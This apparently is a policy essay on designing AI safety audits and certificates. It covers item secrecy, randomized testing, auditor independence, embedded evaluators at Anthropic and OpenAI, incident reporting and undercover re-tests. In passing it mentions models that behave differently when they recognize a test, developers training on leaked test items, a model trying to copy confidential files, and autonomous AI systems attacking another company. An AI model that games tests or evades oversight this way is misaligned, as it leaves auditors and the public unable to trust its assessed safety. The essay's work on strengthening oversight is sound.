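*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing every item together with each model's answers. One example is a basic deduction test from the bAbI benchmark. A typical item states which animals fear which others, adds that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the correct answers. One group contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and another contained almost only "wolf" items. The models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name as well as in reasoning ability, and a total score would not show this.

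Faulty items can also change how models compare. Cruz and Aji report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8k, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude after researchers corrected the benchmark's faulty items. If a certificate had depended on the original version, a regulator would have treated the two models as equals, and neither developer could have shown otherwise without seeing the items.

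As a matter of due process, a developer that fails an audit should also be able to find out why, as Maria can from her reason codes, and challenge the result. An auditor could name the kinds of task a model failed and release a few examples, since it would then lose only those examples for future audits.

### Standard, method and items

The dispute is easier to settle if the auditor treats the standard, the method and the items separately.

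| Part of the audit | Example | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model must refuse at least 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack | Before the audit |
| Method | Time limits, permitted tools, number of attempts, how the grader scores answers, how to appeal | Before the audit |
| Items | The exact requests | After the auditor has stopped using them |

An audit's standard corresponds to the outcome a credit score predicts. FICO says openly that its score predicts serious delinquency, and no borrower can use that fact alone to cheat. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers should generally disclose the outcome they predict, because people can't manipulate the choice of outcome but can debate whether it is the right one. Publishing the audit's method may reveal a weakness in the grader to developers, but it also reveals it to critics. The test items are different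 because a developer can train on them.

Cruz and Aji propose a yearly contest on these lines, which they sum up as "surprise in content, predictability in rules". The organizers publish the rules and a hash of the encrypted tasks. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code, so the organizers cannot secretly alter the tasks after seeing who did well. Developers submit one fixed version of each model before the tasks are revealed. If the organizers find a bug in their own software, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every submission. Afterwards they release the tasks and the scoring code.

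Nobody has yet run such a contest. A developer could still test many versions in private before submitting one, but it couldn't use their scores on these items to choose. If the organizers reach a model only through the developer's servers, they also can't be sure it stays the same throughout the contest. Cruz and Aji would therefore report such results separately, as weaker evidence.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) adds that evaluators should test all models at the same time and then discard the items, because a developer could use what it learns from testing one model to prepare the next. Keeping items secret this way takes a lot of work, since every round needs new ones. Some items, such as detailed requests about biological weapons, are too dangerous ever to publish, but an auditor could give independent reviewers controlled access to them.

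### Measures that are hard to fake

Secrecy matters less if a measure costs little to satisfy honestly and a lot to fake. Suppose a certificate is worth B to a developer, passing honestly costs an honest developer h, and faking a pass costs a careless one f. The certificate distinguishes the two only if h is less than B and f is more than B.

A credit builder loan fails this condition because anyone can buy one cheaply, while a second credit card does better because a bank has to agree to issue it. Suppose an AI audit certificate is worth $1 million in sales. If the audit requires only a written safety policy, a careless developer can have a chatbot write one for almost nothing. If it requires the model to withstand two weeks of attacks by outside specialists, a developer with good safeguards pays little beyond the specialists' fee. A careless developer would have to improve its safeguards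 or find a way to deceive the specialists.

Audits must also be affordable for small honest firms. If an audit costs more than the certificate is worth to them, the lack of a certificate will be better evidence of a developer's size than of its safety.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes four more ways to make a measure harder to game. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

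| Option | Example in an AI audit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer doesn't see the test items | It wears off as people infer the test from repeated results |
| Randomization | The auditor draws 4 of 20 risk areas to test | Luck affects the result, which seems unfair |
| Diversification | The auditor combines hidden tests, attacks by specialists and records of incidents in real use | It costs more, and one trick may defeat several measures |
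| Measures chosen afterwards | The auditor collects records of the model's behavior, then decides which kinds of failure to count | Feedback is slow, and the auditor could favor someone |

Randomization can raise the cost of gaming without making the test longer. Suppose a developer has prepared its model to look safe in 10 of the 20 risk areas and would fail in any other. The chance that all four areas drawn are among those 10 is

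(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ≈ 4%

A developer trying to game the audit would have to prepare for about 17 areas to have an even chance of passing. But if an honest developer's model is dangerous in only one area, the random draw will miss that area 80 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore test every area where a failure could be catastrophic and use chance only to select the items within each area. Drawing the same areas for all developers would also prevent one from getting an easier test than another.

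Manheim warns that using several measures does little if they all have the same weakness. Ten tests are no better than one if the model recognizes all ten as tests, so at least one measure should come from real use. If some measures are chosen after testing, an independent party could choose them, or the auditor could announce in advance that it will draw the weights at random after testing.

Manheim also suggests setting a standard to meet instead of rewarding ever higher scores. This would reduce the pressure to climb a leaderboard, but credit cut-offs show that the pressure then concentrates just below the line. Designers should imagine how people might game a measure before adopting it, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". An AI auditor can go further by having an agent attack the test first, as the Berkeley researchers did with BenchJack.

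### Expiry dates and new versions

A certificate can go out of date because the model has changed or because developers have learned the test. Credit scoring avoids the first problem because the bureau calculates a new score whenever a lender asks for one, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years. A certificate for an AI model should name the exact model and the version of the standard, and expire after a fixed period or a material change to the model, whichever comes first. To avoid a full audit after every small update, the developer and auditor could agree in advance which changes the certificate covers and how the developer will check them. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that contain AI.

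The second problem calls for new versions of the standard, and FICO's experience suggests two difficulties. One is that closing a loophole may hurt honest users, as FICO's attempt to drop authorized-user accounts would have hurt spouses and children. New York's rule that lets employers pool hiring data presents the same difficulty. An employer can use other firms' results to hide its own, but a small employer may have too few applicants for its own audit. The city could let an employer rely on pooled data only until it had enough of its own.

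The other difficulty is that a new version has no effect until relying parties require it, as the long life of Classic FICO in the mortgage market showed. A regulator that adopts a new AI audit standard should therefore set a date after which it will not accept the old one. How long the old standard stays in use also depends on how long certificates last. If auditors may use the old standard until the end of 2027 and certificates last three years, some old certificates will remain valid until the end of 2030. With one-year certificates, the last would expire at the end of 2028. While both versions are in use, developers will tend to choose the one their model passes, like mortgage lenders choosing between two scores, so the overlap should be short.

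When the standard changes, new results are no longer comparable with old ones. SCHUFA told people that they could not compare their old and new scores directly, but many did anyway. One man complained that his score had risen under the old system and fallen sharply under the new one a day later. Similarly, an AI regulator could not tell from the scores alone whether a model that scored 80 under version 3 of an audit was safer than one that scored 85 under version 2.

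An auditor can test a group of models on both versions of an audit to see how the results correspond. It can also reuse some hidden items in the new version to keep results comparable. If a new model does much better on those items than on the fresh ones, the old items may be easier or may have leaked. The longer an auditor reuses items, the more likely they are to leak.

### Whether measurement can keep up

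Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) that better tests, replaced regularly, will not be enough. To game a measure, someone has to understand it, think of a trick and carry it out, and people are often too stubborn or distracted to do this well. With AI, the paper argues, tests feed directly into the reward that a model learns to pursue, so the model can adapt without anyone deciding that it should. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized an emissions test, whereas a model may learn on its own to behave differently in tests. The paper concludes that measurement of AI is inherently unstable and that every useful measure will decay.

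They propose that each major set of tests carry a sunset clause, which would make it invalid unless someone shows that it still works. They would also keep several separate measures instead of combining them into one score, and have a standing body review the tests. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and gains on tests without matching gains in real use.

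Their argument fits training better than auditing. Graders shape a model during training, as the o3 experiment showed, but an outside audit normally leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model can learn from the audit's items only if somebody trains it on them or on similar items, so an auditor can prevent that kind of adaptation. The auditor can less easily prevent a model from applying a general tendency, learned elsewhere, to produce what graders reward.

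Moritz Hardt, who helped develop the strategic classification model described earlier, replies more directly in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. ImageNet, a public test of image recognition, supported progress for nearly a decade despite fierce competition. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size but as different from ImageNet as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, although their accuracy did not carry over even between similar datasets.

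This is good evidence that competition doesn't have to make a measure useless. But a ranking is of limited use to a certifier, which has to know whether a model is safe enough as well as whether it is safer than another. Hardt also warns that language models are a harder case because they are trained on huge collections of web text. Nobody outside the developer knows how much of a test was in that text, and a worse model may score higher because it trained on more of the test.

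He suggests training every model briefly on the same material before testing it, so that all are equally prepared. This resembles Gamba and Hennessy's case in which every borrower uses the same trick and the score loses no information. It could work for an audit of a model's abilities, but it would spoil a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, because the auditor would be teaching it to pass.

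### Where credit is a poor guide

An AI developer that gets hold of a test can start training on it the same day, whereas a borrower needs ten years to build a ten-year record of on-time payments, unless they use someone else's. The medical researchers needed only 330 examples to make their small model memorize the public cases. Scoring companies have managed with formulas that change once every several years, but an AI auditor has to assume that a test item is useless once the developer has seen it. A developer that fails and asks to retake the audit should therefore get new items.

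Cheating on an AI audit can also affect far more people than gaming a credit score. When someone rents an account, only a few lenders misjudge one borrower, so FICO could settle for a filter that misses some renters. If one of 50 certified developers has cheated, the error rate is only 2 percent, but that developer's model may serve hundreds of millions of people. Its users share whatever fault the test missed, so their losses may come all at once.

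AI auditors also have an advantage over FICO because they have far fewer cases. FICO has to score more than 200 million credit files with formulas that run in moments, and nobody can look into each one. An auditor with 50 developers to assess can spend weeks on each, write new test items for every audit, and investigate anything that looks odd.

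## Who should supply the evidence, pay the auditor and check the result

Fresh test items help an auditor less if the developer controls all the other evidence. Credit bureaus had a similar problem when card companies stopped reporting customers' payments to keep rivals from using the data, and the bureaus could not make them resume. An AI developer holds much more of the evidence about itself than any one lender holds about Maria, so it matters what an auditor can get without the developer's consent.

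### Evidence from outside the company

Once a developer releases a model, an auditor can buy access like any other customer. It can also ask for records from businesses that use the model and companies that the model has harmed. Reports from outsiders are valuable partly because the audited party cannot edit them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of audit systems in several fields, notes that Americans declare their income more honestly when banks and employers also report it to the tax authorities. A law could similarly require cloud companies to tell an auditor how much computing power a developer has used.

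But uninvited auditors take legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers ads, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. A legislature could protect people who test AI systems in good faith, as long as they follow basic rules on privacy and security.

Evidence gathered from outside the developer also misses what happens before release. In 2026 autonomous AI systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor needs the developer's permission, or a law granting access, to see training records, internal monitoring and unreleased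 models.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers let outside assessors into their offices in the fall of 2026. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. The company compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and fewer rights to publish.

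On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
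| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

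OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access does not amount to that. The most important restriction may be on conversations. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

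*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that even after an approved conversation, Apollo can use what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell the public that it declined. Managed access has a discouraging precedent in other fields. Raji and colleagues describe a study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

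Anthropic's terms are broader, but redactions can still hide much of what an auditor learns. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, a reason similar to that of the card companies that withheld payment data.

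METR could still tell readers something they would not have learned from Anthropic. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version that METR read, Anthropic called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

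Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to rely on private verdicts like these, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control and so need to see the evidence and argue over it. Anthropic answers that publishing some of the evidence would help malicious actors or competitors. A compromise would be to give the unredacted report to a regulator or to a second group of experts under the same duty of confidentiality. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's managers but still part of the audited party.

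### An experiment with 473 polluters

Unlike consumers, who do not hire FICO, AI developers usually choose their auditors. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

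The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings shortly afterward. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

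Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Many auditors worked under both systems, and the same firm would report truthfully under the new one and falsely under the old one, so the difference did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

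The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which would move a typical plant to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. The heaviest polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts. Honest audits thus led the plants to improve, but they would probably have had little effect if the regulator had ignored the reports.

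The experiment tested several changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Back-checks might have achieved little if plants could still dismiss a strict auditor, and so might random assignment if nobody checked the readings.

Gujarat's reforms would also be harder to apply to AI than to air pollution. Gujarat had a fixed legal limit, instruments that gave a second technician roughly the same answer, and many auditors who could measure dust in a chimney. Few organizations can assess the most capable AI models, so assigning auditors at random would sometimes give a developer one that lacked the right skills. But a regulator could still choose the auditor from a short list, pay it from a levy on developers, and have someone else repeat part of the work.

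### Payment in other fields

Raji and colleagues cite research finding that car owners who could choose their inspector chose lenient ones and stopped going to stations that failed their cars. They report similar patterns among credit rating agencies and supply chain auditors. In their view, an audit whose target picks and pays the auditor and sets the scope and access may be no different in practice from an internal audit.

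Auditors may also be lenient because they hope to sell the client something else. Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after Andersen had approved its accounts. Emissions stations that had more to sell to car owners were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But one study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such effect.

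Auditing without payment removes only part of the conflict of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, but Anthropic and OpenAI supplied computing resources. OpenAI also decides whether Transluce gets more access, and the two organizations plan a larger assessment in 2027 whose details are not final. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

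Long relationships can have a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at factories they had visited before. But the evidence for forcing auditors to rotate is mixed, because auditors who stay also learn how a client works. A new auditor at a large AI developer could spend much of a six-week visit locating the records. Rotating the person who leads the audit, as American law requires in financial auditing, would lose less of this knowledge than replacing the whole auditing organization.

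### Licenses for auditors

In Raji and colleagues' survey, every audit scheme that lets the audited party choose and pay the auditor also has some form of accreditation. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. One study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of whom audited foreign companies. Raji and colleagues suggest a similar board for AI. It could set rules on independence, discipline auditors who break them, and ban auditors from selling other services to the parties they audit.

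Whether AI evaluators should need a license became a point of dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not have required one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). They also objected that the draft let the government block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, on overriding state laws, because its wording was "not precise enough".

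Cotra's point about immature science is a reason not to license auditors, since an exam could test only methods that nobody has shown to work. Licenses could also keep out small research groups, which have found many of the known problems, and favor large consulting firms that have staff to handle the paperwork. But without licenses, a developer can hire the most lenient auditor it finds, and a customer who sees the certificate cannot tell that auditor from METR.

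A license that governs conduct avoids most of this difficulty. A licensing body does not need settled science to check whether an auditor owns shares in the developer, sells it consulting, keeps proper records, or lets others repeat its tests. It could withdraw the license from an auditor whose results repeatedly failed a back-check, and add requirements on technical method once evaluators agree on some.

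### Firms that prepare developers for audits

If certificates become valuable, firms will offer to help developers get them, just as credit repair organizations offer to help borrowers improve their credit. Many of these firms will be useful, because a small company may need help writing down how its system works, as a borrower may need help disputing a false entry.

Some rules in the Credit Repair Organizations Act would transfer easily to AI audits, such as its ban on making misleading statements to a credit bureau or advising others to make them. An equivalent for AI would make an adviser liable for telling a developer to hide failed tests or to train a model on leaked test items. It would be easier to enforce than the credit version, because regulators would have dozens of audits to examine instead of millions of letters. The developer should also have to tell the auditor who helped it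 prepare, and no firm should audit a client it has advised.

The act's ban on payment in advance needs more care when applied to AI advisers. It protects poor borrowers from paying for nothing, but a large developer can protect itself by contract. An adviser paid only when its client passed would also have a stronger reason to cheat. The telemarketing rule is a better model, which makes a credit repair firm show that its result has lasted more than six months before it collects a fee. A developer could hold back part of an adviser's fee until the system passed a re-test with new items six months later. The adviser would then earn less from a trick that worked only on the original items.

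### Appeals that an auditor can survive

Credit disputes show how an AI developer could abuse a right to challenge audit findings. A credit repair clinic that keeps sending dispute letters eventually gets some accurate entries removed, and a large developer can afford more lawyers than a clinic can.

A fee would not stop this. Suppose an appeal costs $50,000, refundable if it succeeds, and a certificate is worth $1 million in sales. A developer that deserved to fail but has a 10 percent chance of winning expects to lose $45,000 in fees and gain $100,000 in sales, so it will appeal. The fee might instead deter a small developer with a good case. A better rule is to allow one appeal for each finding, decided by someone other than the original auditor, and a second only if the developer has new evidence.

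Credit clinics profit when furnishers don't answer disputes, because the disputed items are then deleted. In an AI audit, a disputed finding should stand until someone has reviewed it. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the case could pass to another reviewer at the first one's expense. The deadline should be short, because a developer with a good case may lose sales while waiting.

A corrected report should not erase the original. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of a risk report that Anthropic had written in February. One covered the report as METR first received it, and the other took account of planned changes. METR recommended that readers use the first review, in which it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Similarly, after Maria catches up on a late bill, her credit file still shows that she was late.

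If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access at OpenAI, it appeals first to its contact at the company, then to executives and the board committee. An outside arbitrator would be more convincing, especially once audits carry legal consequences.

### Why failures are too rare to check a certificate

A scoring company can refit its formula because it sees millions of people repay or default. A certifier would like to make the same kind of check, by seeing whether certified systems cause fewer serious incidents than others. Suppose 2 percent of certified systems and 4 percent of uncertified ones have such an incident in a year. The number of systems needed in each group is about

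n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With only 50 systems in each group, the certified group has a 39 percent chance of having at least as many incidents as the other, even though its true rate is half as high.

| What the certifier counts | Certified systems | Other systems | Systems needed in each group |
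|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| Near misses, if ten times as common | 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| Disasters | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | about 235,000 |

The calculation could work for hiring software or customer service chatbots, since thousands of companies use them, but it cannot work for the handful of frontier developers. Adding up years helps a little, but 100 systems in each group would take over 11 years to supply 1,140 system-years, and by then both the systems and the audit would have changed.

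Even a clear difference could arise because audits prevent incidents or because careful developers are more likely to seek certificates, just as people whose credit was recovering were more likely to take credit builder loans. The certificate would point to a safer system either way, which is enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but a regulator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know whether the audits themselves prevent incidents.

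### Incident reports and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a model tries to copy confidential files and a safeguard stops it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a certifier can learn from them sooner. The Federal Aviation Administration has long collected reports of them. Raji and colleagues propose a national system for reporting AI incidents, citing evidence that voluntary reports can be informative. Complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections, and reports of bad reactions to new vaccines helped identify real safety problems.

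Incident reports also depend on who files them. Suppose certified developers report 90 percent of their incidents and others report 40 percent. If the true rates are 2 and 4 percent, the reported rates are 1.8 and 1.6 percent, so the certified systems look worse. A certifier that punished developers for reporting would widen the gap. It could instead treat prompt reports leniently, penalize concealment heavily, and compare developers' reports with those of customers and victims. Residents of poorer neighborhoods tend to complain less to city hotlines, so the certifier should also look for harm among people who are unlikely to report it. The CFPB found that an open complaint system can fill up with reports from people who have something to gain, and here those people might be a developer's competitors.

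Developers know about most near misses only through their own monitoring, and weak monitoring finds fewer of them. An auditor therefore has to test the monitoring before it can interpret a developer's count of near misses. METR has done some of this testing at Anthropic, where one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also plans to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehavior that existing monitors may have missed.

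### Checking the auditor and the released model

Back-checks, in which a second team repeats some of an auditor's tests, can be done before anything goes wrong. If the second team repeats a random 20 percent of the results, an auditor who has falsified ten of them has an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The developer has to keep the exact version of the model that the first team tested, and both teams need enough attempts at each task to tell a false result from ordinary variation. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

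A back-check can show that an auditor measured badly, but if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, the auditor and the back-check team will get the same wrong answer. Tests after release can catch some of this behavior. The auditor opens an ordinary customer account without identifying itself and gives the model tasks like those real customers bring. Health care has precedents for this approach. Patients at 205 English hospitals rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods, and another study found that unannounced visits gave better information about the quality of care in nursing homes.

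An unannounced re-test would also show whether the developer had changed the model since the audit, or was selling a different version than it had submitted. If the released model did clearly worse than the audited one, the certificate could be suspended until the developer explained the difference. The auditor would still have to make its test tasks hard to tell from real work, perhaps by adapting records that customers had agreed to share.
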